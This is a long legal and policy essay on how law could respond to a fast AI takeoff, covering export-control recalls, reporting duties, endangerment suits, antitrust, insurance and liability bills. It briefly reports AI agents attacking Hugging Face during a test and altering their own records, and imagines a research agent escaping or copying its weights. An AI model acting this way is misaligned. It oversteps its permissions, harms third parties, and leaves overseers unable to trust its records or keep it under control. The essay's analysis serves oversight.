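It is unclear how much danger the order removed. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the flaw could make a cyber weapon work. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that every model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could reproduce the one attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, including competitors', so others could check. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often.

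The order may have been unlawful. A customer sends a question to a model and gets an answer back, but doesn't receive the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this exchange as releasing the technology, because the department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could answer that foreign companies can train copies on a model's answers. Another company challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the department lifted it a week later. Anthropic had complied and negotiated instead of waiting for a ruling, so the department got what it wanted without first having to defend its reading of the law.

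Rozenshtein thinks the law fits best where Anthropic's own foreign staff handle model weights, the numbers that make up a model. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it. The department could therefore restrict an unreleased model too, and lock out some of the researchers best able to fix it. But American citizens and permanent residents could keep working. If Northgate had automated most of its research, its AI agents probably could too, since an agent has no nationality. So an export control could slow a company's secret research but is a poor tool for stopping it.

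The letter also worked only because Anthropic could still switch off its models. Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

### A licensing system without a statute

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for showing new models to the government and disclaimed mandatory licensing. An essay in Just Security argued that courts would immediately block any permit scheme that lacked a plausible basis in statute. Export law gave the department a statutory basis that remained plausible for as long as the department needed it.

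On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch about two weeks later. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the framework. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only.

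In an October piece for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, Adam Conner (2026) points out that the government still hasn't published the framework, so outsiders don't know which models it covers or who has seen it. A company can't easily challenge a rule it hasn't read. Even when Lutnick let some organisations use Mythos 5 again, he reserved the right to change the list of organisations at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

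Conner worries mainly about abuse, such as an administration giving one political party early access to a new model, or holding back a company's model to help a rival in which the president's family has invested. He has no evidence that either has happened. But Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had used its supply-chain power to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance". The appeals court in Washington viewed the parallel designation differently, holding that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing some military tasks. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the defense secretary also failed to give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

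Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in a statute. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, if the government had to disclose what it was doing and a court could review it. Review after the fact need not delay an emergency order. If the law had required officials to justify a recall to a judge within, say, ten days, they could still have acted on the evening of 12 June, but they would have had to produce their evidence before the end of the month.

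### Privacy regulators and OpenAI's promises to California

European privacy regulators can also act without first going to court. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, citing the lack of age checks and of a legal basis for using the data in training. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and a way for people to object. In January 2025 the same regulator ordered a block on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek two days after asking the company for information.

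Privacy regulators can act before a model is released, because training often uses personal data. In August 2024 Ireland's regulator went to court to stop the social network X from training its chatbot Grok on Europeans' posts, and X agreed within days to suspend the practice. But if Northgate trained a dangerous agent mostly on computer code and text written by its earlier models, privacy regulators might have little to object to.

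California negotiated for a different kind of fast power. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise charitable assets. When the company restructured in October 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose the change in return for written commitments. One gives a safety committee of the nonprofit the power to halt a model's release, even if the company's ordinary rules would allow it. Another requires directors of the commercial company to ignore shareholders' profits when deciding safety and security questions.

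The committee could stop a release in an afternoon without proving anything to a judge. But its members are OpenAI's own directors, and in May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 organisations questioned whether the board was independent enough and asked Bonta to revisit the deal (Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). If OpenAI broke a commitment, Bonta would have to go to court to enforce it, like anyone else. Halting a release would not necessarily stop internal use. The commitments were already in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

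### Duties to tell the government

The government learned about the flaw in Fable 5 because another company had tested a public model. If Northgate used its most capable agent only internally, no outside tester would find its flaws, and officials wouldn't know to use their emergency powers, however strong. Some newer laws therefore require developers to report dangers before anyone is hurt.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally will get around human oversight. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every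 three months. Officials might therefore get two summaries during a six-month takeoff, and the second could arrive as the takeoff ended.

Serious incidents have shorter deadlines. A developer must report one within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Deceiving the developer to escape monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the model does it outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents altered some of their own records during the Hugging Face attack, so lawyers could argue about whether the law covered the attack.

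SB 53 doesn't let the state stop a model. Only the attorney general can enforce it, through penalties of up to $1 million per violation, less than half an hour of Anthropic's revenue at its early 2026 rate. The law is more useful as a source of evidence. An honest but alarming risk summary from a company could give the attorney general grounds to seek an injunction under another law.

Whistleblowers are a check on that honesty. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must give staff an anonymous way to report internally. An employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court for a quick injunction. But the protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. A contractor who maintains Northgate's servers and notices copies of the agent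 in the wrong place would have to rely on older, more general laws.

New York's RAISE Act, most of whose duties begin in January 2027, largely follows California's law but shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours. Legislators removed its whistleblower section before passing it, so employees who report problems must rely on the state's general labour law for protection.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to demand documents from developers of the most capable models, evaluate the models itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model will take more than 10²⁵ operations, so the notice may be due while the model is still in training. A voluntary code of practice gives companies five days to report that a model has copied its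 own weights out of their systems. However, most of these duties apply only if the developer puts the model on the European market. The Act largely exempts research before that point, so lawyers disagree about how far it covers a model that a company keeps for its own research.

Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI wants the government to have more visibility into internal deployments, the ability to investigate serious incidents, and a response plan before the next incident. Investigation matters most in a fast takeoff, because developers can report only what they have noticed. A 24-hour reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have started while OpenAI was still unaware of the attack on Hugging Face.

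### Suing over the danger itself

David Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, has asked whether it is already illegal to build a technology that could kill huge numbers of people if it malfunctions. If it is, a prosecutor or plaintiff could go to court before any harm occurs. Krueger points to laws against public nuisance and reckless endangerment, the crime of putting others in serious danger. He compares AI companies to a builder who uses substandard materials in a bridge. He admits that such a case would be highly unusual and that several people he spoke to, who know more than he does, were pessimistic about it.

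The obstacle Krueger takes most seriously is that American law mostly stops people from repeating conduct that has already killed someone. A court would have to decide whether AI development is similar enough to known kinds of recklessness. Krueger would cite deaths that chatbots have contributed to, and compare an AI system to a dangerous pet that its owner has failed to restrain.

A criminal case doesn't need an injured victim. In New York, recklessly creating a substantial risk of serious injury is a crime, though California has no equally general offence. Executives who have publicly warned of extinction would struggle to deny knowing about the risk. But prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the risk was substantial, and qualified experts would testify that it wasn't.

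A private plaintiff in federal court would first need standing, which requires a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent. In Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), the Supreme Court held that a feared injury must be "certainly impending". The case must also be ripe, meaning it doesn't depend on events that may never happen. Federal courts are also reluctant to hear complaints that the whole public shares, and extinction threatens everyone equally. When opponents of the Large Hadron Collider sued in Hawaii, an appeals court ruled in 2010 that a speculative fear of the Earth's destruction was not an injury.

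State courts can be more open to acting before anyone is hurt. In the 1970s a company was burying toxic waste above an abandoned mine in Wilsonville, Illinois. Nobody had been hurt, but experts testified that the ground could sink and release the chemicals. In 1981 the state's highest court upheld an order to close the site and remove the waste, because the danger was highly probable. One judge added that courts should accept a lower probability when the possible harm is very severe. If other courts adopted that judge's reasoning, it would help Krueger a great deal, since his argument depends on an enormous harm whose probability is disputed.

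The Wilsonville case took about four years, so an endangerment claim isn't necessarily quick. Such a claim might work best as the basis for a preliminary injunction, but a judge would have to conclude within weeks that the plaintiff would probably win an almost unprecedented case. California's nuisance claim against OpenAI has better prospects because the state can point to attacks that have already happened.

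### Antitrust law and a voluntary slowdown

The fastest way to slow a takeoff might be for the companies to agree to slow down, but antitrust law can get in the way. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

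Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable limits to competition, and successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. Subscribers suing AI companies would have to show that the companies agreed to slow down, and public statements by several executives that a slowdown would be wise are weak evidence of that. A pact to stop training above a certain capability would be much easier to challenge in court, and good intentions might not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

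An agreement between companies to pause together carries the most legal risk. A narrower agreement would be legally safer. Companies can usually share information about security flaws or develop common safety tests without limiting what anyone sells. Each company can also pause on its own, but it has the least reason to do so when it is in a race.

Most antitrust experts who answered a business group's question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Companies that agree to slow down under an exemption could also use the agreement to keep prices high and exclude new competitors. The companies can lawfully lobby together for a statute that slows all of them, but Congress would have to pass it in time.

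## Whether damages deter companies that could not pay them

A company can't lose more than it owns, however much a court orders it to pay. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is much larger than the most its owners can expect to lose:

Expected harm: 1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion

Owners' expected loss: 1% × $100 billion = $1 billion

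If a $3 billion safety programme would remove the risk, society should want the company to buy it, but the owners would lose money if it did. Shavell named this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. A company is judgment-proof if it couldn't pay the damages a court would award.

The incentive is even weaker for precautions that only limit the damage. Suppose a better way of cutting off escaped agents halved the harm to $500 billion without making an escape less likely. The expected harm would fall by $5 billion, but an escape would still bankrupt the company, so its owners would save nothing.

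Criminals who misuse AI are often judgment-proof too. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of terrorists who use AI to build a biological weapon. They have little that a court could seize, which is one reason to consider making the developer liable, though that helps only if the developer can pay.

### What developers could pay

In his 2025 study of insurance, Trout asked which AI companies could survive an unexpected bill of about $20 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft clearly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Small developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic might have raised the money, unless the disaster had frightened investors off.

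Trout put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion. By June 2026 it was $965 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). At that value, a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in harm would cost the owners up to $9.65 billion in expectation, nearly all of the $10 billion in expected harm. The owners would bear a smaller share of the harm from larger disasters. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. A 1 percent risk of that much harm amounts to $160 billion in expected harm, of which Anthropic's owners would bear about 6 percent.

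A company's valuation also rests mostly on future profits, which a disaster could destroy before any court ruled. If Anthropic lost 80 percent of its value first, its victims could collect at most $193 billion. The prospect of losing nearly everything would still give the owners a strong reason to prevent the accident, but most of that reason would exist without tort law.

Trout was surprised to conclude that companies' inability to pay damages isn't the main problem with the industry's incentives. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. That is only an intuition, but he also points to over-confident founders, safety research that rivals can copy, and a race for market share. A developer might also expect the government to rescue it if officials considered it vital to national security.

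### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves against lawsuits by shareholders, who can't easily complain about a disclosed risk, so the warnings don't show that the company expects to pay for a catastrophe. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) objects that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus to cover them. But like other public warnings, the filing could help an injured stranger such as Harrow show that a company foresaw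 the danger.

### Evidence from other industries

Several studies that Trout cites suggest that companies respond to what they can be made to pay. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) compared American industries with different exposure to hazards that cause harm years later, such as carcinogenic chemicals. They estimated that the wish to escape liability had increased the number of small companies by about 20 percent between 1967 and 1980. A small company can go bankrupt when the claims arrive, without affecting the rest of the industry.

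Boomhower (2019) studied a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers post financial security against the damage they might leave behind. Small producers cut their output, and their environmental record improved substantially. Larger, cleaner companies made up most of the lost production, so the state's total output hardly changed.

Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) studied what happened when Michigan closed a public fund that paid to clean up leaks from underground fuel tanks. Tank owners then had to buy private insurance, which cost more for riskier tanks. Using 14 years of records from individual sites, the study estimated that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20 percent, preventing over 3,000 leaks in eight years.

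The evidence on ordinary tort liability is weaker. Some American states adopted "no-fault" car insurance, which limits injured people's right to sue. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) compared states from 1970 to 1998 and estimated that these laws raised traffic deaths by several percent. But Trout reports that the wider research has found no conclusive evidence that no-fault laws increase accidents. More liability for defective products sometimes has little or no effect on safety, perhaps because customers already avoid dangerous products. Trout therefore expects liability to matter most when the victims are strangers, like Harrow.

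The fuel-tank result best supports compulsory insurance, but it comes from an industry where leaks are common and owners know how to prevent them. Nobody can run the same comparison for a catastrophe that has never happened. Part of the improvement in Texas came from production moving to bigger companies, but the companies closest to building superhuman AI are already among the biggest in the world.

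### What insurers will cover

Compulsory insurance is the standard remedy for judgment-proofness, because the company has to pay premiums whether or not it could pay the damages. If the insurer charges less for safer systems, the company saves money by taking care. But insurers can cover only a small part of a catastrophe. Trout found that the largest liability and property policies cover a few billion dollars, and that a company holding several might be covered for $20 billion at most. In the first example, adding $20 billion of insurance to the company's $100 billion would raise the expected payment from $1 billion to $1.2 billion, still far below $10 billion. American property and casualty insurers together had about $1.1 trillion of spare capital, so a single $1 trillion disaster would use up nearly all of it.

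Insurers offer AI companies far less than $20 billion. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, cites a report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. People in the industry told Trout that a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover might cost 6 to 10 percent of the sum insured each year. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent.

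Many insurers are preparing to stop covering AI under ordinary business policies. More than 60 filed to exclude it in 2026, according to CSIS, and state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests by April. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Insurers may not all use their exclusions once approved, and AIG said it had no current plans to do so. In July, the organisation that writes standard American policy wording confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents, 11 days before OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

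Specialist insurers have started to sell separate AI policies. Armilla covers failures such as invented facts and poor performance, up to $25 million per customer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, covers up to $50 million. Munich Re pays out if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. These policies might cover Harrow's $4 million loss, depending on their terms, but they cover only a tiny fraction of what the catastrophes in dispute would cost.

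CSIS worries that businesses won't use AI they can't insure, and says insurers are "regulating by withdrawal". That pressure falls mainly on customers. A hospital may refuse to use an uninsured system, but a developer can keep training models without insurance if it has enough money. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds.

### When insurers make companies safer

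Insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else will pay for their accidents. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent accidents outweigh this effect. The insurer might inspect a company, charge it more for bad practices or refuse to cover it.

He expects insurers to try hardest to prevent accidents when they have a few large customers and could lose a great deal on each. Policies above about $100 million get much more attention than small ones. A specialist insurer does better than a general one, and a mutual, which its customers own, often does best because the customers share the savings from fewer accidents. An insurer with little competition has more reason to pay for safety research, since few rivals could use the results to win its customers.

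Under negligence law, an insurer can save money by preventing harm or by helping its customer avoid blame. Following industry practice is usually a good defence, so a dominant insurer might prefer to keep the industry's standards low. Strict liability removes that incentive, because the insurer pays for the harm even if every developer is equally careless.

Cyber insurance shows how this can go wrong. CSIS describes work by the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff, who found that insurers competed on price and never learned to see inside their customers' security systems. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance further attacks. Trout points out that cyber insurance has been profitable and that premiums covered the losses from the large attacks of 2017. Both accounts can be right, because an insurer can set premiums correctly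 on average without making anyone safer.

Trout would set compulsory catastrophe cover for AI at perhaps $2 billion or more. He rules out captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover, because a developer's captive would share its optimism and gain little from challenging it. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both explored captives. Trout has a financial interest because his employer sells AI insurance, but he opposes a broad requirement for small policies, the kind of rule that would probably bring such a company the most customers.

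His case is weakest for dangers that nobody has thought of, because an insurer can ask only about risks that someone has imagined, such as an agent escaping its test environment. Insurers have priced nuclear accidents fairly well, but the September 11 attacks and the long COVID-19 lockdowns caught many of them unprepared.

### The nuclear model

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for insuring a catastrophe. In the 1950s, insurers wouldn't cover American reactors at any price that power companies could afford, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Today each operator must buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than that policy covers, the operators of all the country's reactors share the excess until the total, including the insurance, reaches roughly $16 billion. They owe nothing beyond that.

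Liability for a serious accident is also strict and, in effect, falls only on the operator, whose cover pays claims even if a supplier caused the fault. Victims don't have to work out whom to sue, and insurers don't have to cover the same accident for several companies. Trout's scheme for AI developers, which is modelled on the Act, would copy the cap, strict liability and the single responsible company.

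American Nuclear Insurers, which provides the private insurance, employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants and adjusts premiums based on what they find. The government once charged operators for the protection it provided, but it based the fee on a plant's maximum power output. Trout notes that this gave operators no reason to run existing plants more carefully.

Insurance and inspections did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Afterwards, nuclear plant operators created an institute to inspect one another's plants and a mutual insurer that requires its customers to belong to the institute. The institute once got two senior executives fired by passing its unheeded warnings to their company's board and the federal regulator. Trout considers this system unusually effective, although he gives some credit to the regulator's power to revoke licences. Companies with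 close ties can also help keep evidence hidden. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies started to come out, and other operators pressed the two to settle.

Oxford Law Blogs describes a proposal to make frontier AI companies jointly pay for any catastrophe that bankrupts one of them, which would give them a reason to watch one another. Reactor operators have shared the excess costs of an accident since 1975, but Trout observes that they didn't police each other effectively until after Three Mile Island. By then they had seen how one company's accident could damage them all.

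CSIS doubts that the nuclear model fits AI. About a hundred American reactors operate at known sites under one regulator, while a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. This is a good objection to copying the Act for every use of AI, but it is weaker for an agent that escapes from a developer's own computers, because only a few companies run the most capable models and the law could assign responsibility to them in advance.

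Weil objects to the cap because he thinks liability's key advantage is that it directly addresses the risks developers create for other people. A cap would leave the public to bear part of the largest risks. Trout suggested in 2024 that raising a cap far above $200 billion would make developers build less without making them more careful. Under a $200 billion cap, a company facing a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in harm would have an expected liability of $2 billion, and reducing the harm to $300 billion would not lower it.

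Trout replies that bankruptcy already caps what a company pays. Without any legal limit, the $100 billion company in the first example expects to pay only $1 billion. It would expect to pay more under a $200 billion cap if it had to insure the other $100 billion, but that is five times the maximum insurance in his later study. The reply also fails for a very rich company, since a $200 billion cap would cut what a company worth $965 billion expects to pay from $9.65 billion to $2 billion. Weil's objection has therefore become stronger as the leading developers have grown.

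### How a race changes the sum

A company in a race may not expect to be around to pay, even if it could afford the damages today. Suppose it faces a 1 percent risk of an accident that would lead to a $50 billion judgment in four years. Its managers see three possible futures, with invented probabilities:

| The company's position in four years | Probability | What the judgment would cost it |
|---|---|---|
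| It has won the race and no court can make it pay | 20% | Nothing |
| A rival has overtaken it and it has no money left | 50% | Nothing |
| It is one of several solvent companies | 30% | $50 billion |

If the managers discounted future costs at 10 percent a year and were sure of being solvent and within reach of the courts, the threat of damages would be equivalent to a cost of about $342 million today. With these probabilities, the figure falls to about $102 million, or about $171 million if the courts could still make a winner pay. The largest reduction comes from the chance of losing the race, which applies even if the managers don't believe AI will put its owner above the law.

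Racing also makes care more expensive. Suppose fixing the flaw would take three months and reduce the company's chance of winning by one percentage point. If winning is worth $1 trillion, the delay has an expected cost of $10 billion, about a hundred times the value of the threat of damages. Even if the company were certain to pay the judgment tomorrow, the judgment's expected cost would be only $500 million. So faster courts would not be enough to deter the company, nor would more insurance that only ensured victims could collect.

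Trout thinks the AI industry is in roughly this position. When he wrote in 2025, investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its previous year's revenue, which makes sense only if they expected it to win a very large market. For a young company that loses money every year, falling behind is a more obvious threat than a rare catastrophe. Competition still gives companies a reason to fix faults that annoy customers, such as made-up answers, because customers can switch to a more reliable model, but much less reason to prepare for an accident that may never happen. As evidence, Trout cites reports of companies rushing their tests for dangerous abilities, or finishing them after release.

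Insurance could help with the delay because premiums are due now, whoever wins the race. At 10 percent of the sum insured, $20 billion of cover would cost $2 billion a year, if anyone would sell it. That is far more than the $102 million threat of a lawsuit but less than the $10 billion cost of waiting. An insurer's power to refuse cover would matter more than its prices. If the law required insurance before training and the insurer applied the same safety conditions to every developer, a careful company would lose less ground because its rivals would have to wait too.

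The rule would have to cover all serious competitors, including those in other countries. The insurer would also need to check systems often, because commercial policies commonly last a year. A developer could insure an agent that needs constant human help and, before the renewal date, be running an agent that does the company's research on its own.

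## Whether the law can be prepared in advance

Because courts would be too slow, legislatures would have to settle liability rules before a fast takeoff began. The European Union has done this for AI that injures people or damages their belongings. The United States has not, and some proposals in Congress would stop states from trying. Governments could also make courts faster, and developers could build AI agents that obey the law without waiting for a court.

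### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A European court would therefore not have to decide whether Northgate's agent is a product, though an American court would.

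A manufacturer must compensate the people its product injures if the product was less safe than the public can reasonably expect, even if the manufacturer was careful. Once a victim has a plausible case, the developer must hand over relevant evidence, and if it doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the technology is so complex that victims would struggle to prove a defect, they only have to show that one is likely. The court must then presume the defect, though the developer can try to rebut this. Neither a contract nor a national law can limit what victims recover, so an EU country couldn't cap these claims as the United States caps claims against nuclear operators.

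A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This could be a wide exception for very capable AI, because researchers often can't explain a model's behaviour even after an accident. But the directive's preamble makes developers responsible if they design a system that can develop unexpected behaviour, and courts will have to reconcile the two. A country may remove the defence for particular kinds of product if it can show that this serves the public interest.

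Harrow would get nothing, because the directive compensates only people and excludes purely financial losses and property used exclusively for business. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for companies that sell AI agents under their own brand, which will owe compensation for harm to people but not for lost money. A customer who fell ill after eating Harrow's spoiled fish might have a claim, and so could the parents of a teenager who died after talking to a chatbot.

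The directive may cover some internal deployment. It applies to products that a company uses commercially in the EU but never sells, and a company that develops software for its own use counts as a manufacturer. Northgate could therefore be liable for a research agent it ran in Dublin, but probably not for one it ran only in California. For products from abroad, victims can sue the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. This partly solves the problem of collecting damages from a foreign developer.

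For a fast takeoff, the directive's main benefit is that lawyers can tell managers today what a company will owe if its AI injures someone. But the directive only compensates actual losses, so it does nothing about dangers that haven't yet hurt anyone, and a near miss would cost a developer very little.

Two years' notice was too short for Austria. EU members must write the directive into national law by 9 December, but five days before the deadline the Austrian government had not yet sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Until a country passes such a law, victims there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company.

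A second European law would have helped companies like Harrow. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims easier to prove, partly by letting courts presume that a developer's carelessness had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 in a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament demanded a new liability law. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

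Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants the new law to cover testing and development as well as sales. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) notes that recent incidents have also raised the question of who is responsible for harm that occurs before commercial release. After the attack on Hugging Face, Sam Altman suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, and OpenAI would be one of the first companies covered.

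### American liability bills

The leading American proposals would pull the law in opposite directions:

| Proposal | Latest known stage | Main effect | What it would leave in a fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | In the Senate, no recorded vote | Makes AI a product under federal law | Probably agents that a developer never sells |
| Rhode Island S0358 | In committee, June 2025 | Makes developers liable when AI does what would be a tort by a person | Dangers that haven't hurt anyone |
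| Future of Life Institute model bill | Published July 2026 | Strict liability for catastrophes | Near misses, and damages too large to pay |
| California SB 813 | Proposed in 2025 | Protects developers that follow outside standards | Standards that fall behind the technology |
| House draft | Released June 2026 | Requires audits and suspends some state AI laws for three years | Gaps that states might have filled |
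| Senate draft | Reported September 2026 | Creates a duty of care and a power to block models, and overrides state AI laws | Dangers that officials don't know about |

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office, says the bill would classify AI systems as products, which would settle the question Ramakrishnan found open in every state. According to the tracking site PolicyRisk, breaking a safety law would count as a defect, and courts could infer a defect from some incidents. Three more senators signed on in March 2026. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

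Rhode Island's bill takes the approach Weil favours and adds a rule about intent. Some torts require proof of what the defendant was thinking, which makes little sense for a machine. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) explains that a court would presume the AI had the necessary state of mind unless the developer proved otherwise. Victims of fraud by an AI agent would no longer have to show that software can intend to deceive.

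The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that legislatures can adopt. It would make developers strictly liable when a frontier model causes any of the following, in one event or over 12 months:

- at least 100 deaths
- serious injury to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion of property damage

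A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted on its own. If it published a model's weights, it would stay liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes that other people caused with them. It also could not use contracts to shift its liability to its customers.

Harrow's $4 million loss is far below the threshold, but 250 similar accidents in a year would reach it. The rule could apply to a model that did moderate damage in many places. One alarming accident that did little damage would still fall under ordinary negligence law, so the bill does not replace Weil's or Hanson's near-miss damages. The institute's summary does not mention compulsory insurance, which both Weil and Trout want. The EU directive does not require it, but lets countries set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies. It also requires the Commission to report on the availability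 of insurance by December 2030, which could be after a takeoff has ended.

Support for stricter liability grew after the summer's agent incidents. By early October, a bipartisan group of senators wanted civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. By then, a House Democrat had drafted a bill to make suing developers easier, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that such rules might not work and could curtail open-source development. The rules might also push AI companies into their customers' businesses, presumably because a developer that pays for its customers' accidents would rather run the service itself.

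### Shields and federal pre-emption

Other proposals would protect developers from lawsuits. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes immunity as a "carrot" that governments can offer in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. The idea addresses Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages companies from investigating and disclosing risks.

California's SB 813 would have given developers a shield from liability if they complied with standards set by third parties. In a fast takeoff, the shield could outlast the standard's usefulness. Suppose experts write a good standard for agents that work for a day without supervision, and eight months later Northgate runs agents that do its research for weeks. Northgate could meet the old standard and keep its immunity while facing risks the experts never considered. A shield that expired after six months, or whenever a model passed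 a set level of ability, would reduce this problem.

AI Frontiers doubts that enough qualified auditors exist, and warns of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of safer systems. It also thinks that state officials and judges lack the expertise to oversee AI, and that dozens of different state laws would burden small companies most. It therefore wants Congress to set one national rule. The concern about conflicting laws is reasonable, because developers sell the same model everywhere, and 38 states enacted about 100 AI measures in 2025, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

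Congress can override, or pre-empt, state law. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI rules, but the Senate removed it. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House bill with a three-year version, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The bill would suspend state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

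This draft would probably leave ordinary negligence law in place, since that law applies to everyone and doesn't target AI, but it would probably override a state law like Rhode Island's. Three years is longer than the takeoffs the AI Futures Project describes, so if Congress left a gap, no state could fill it before the takeoff was over. The draft's twice-yearly audits of leading developers could happen only once or twice during such a takeoff.

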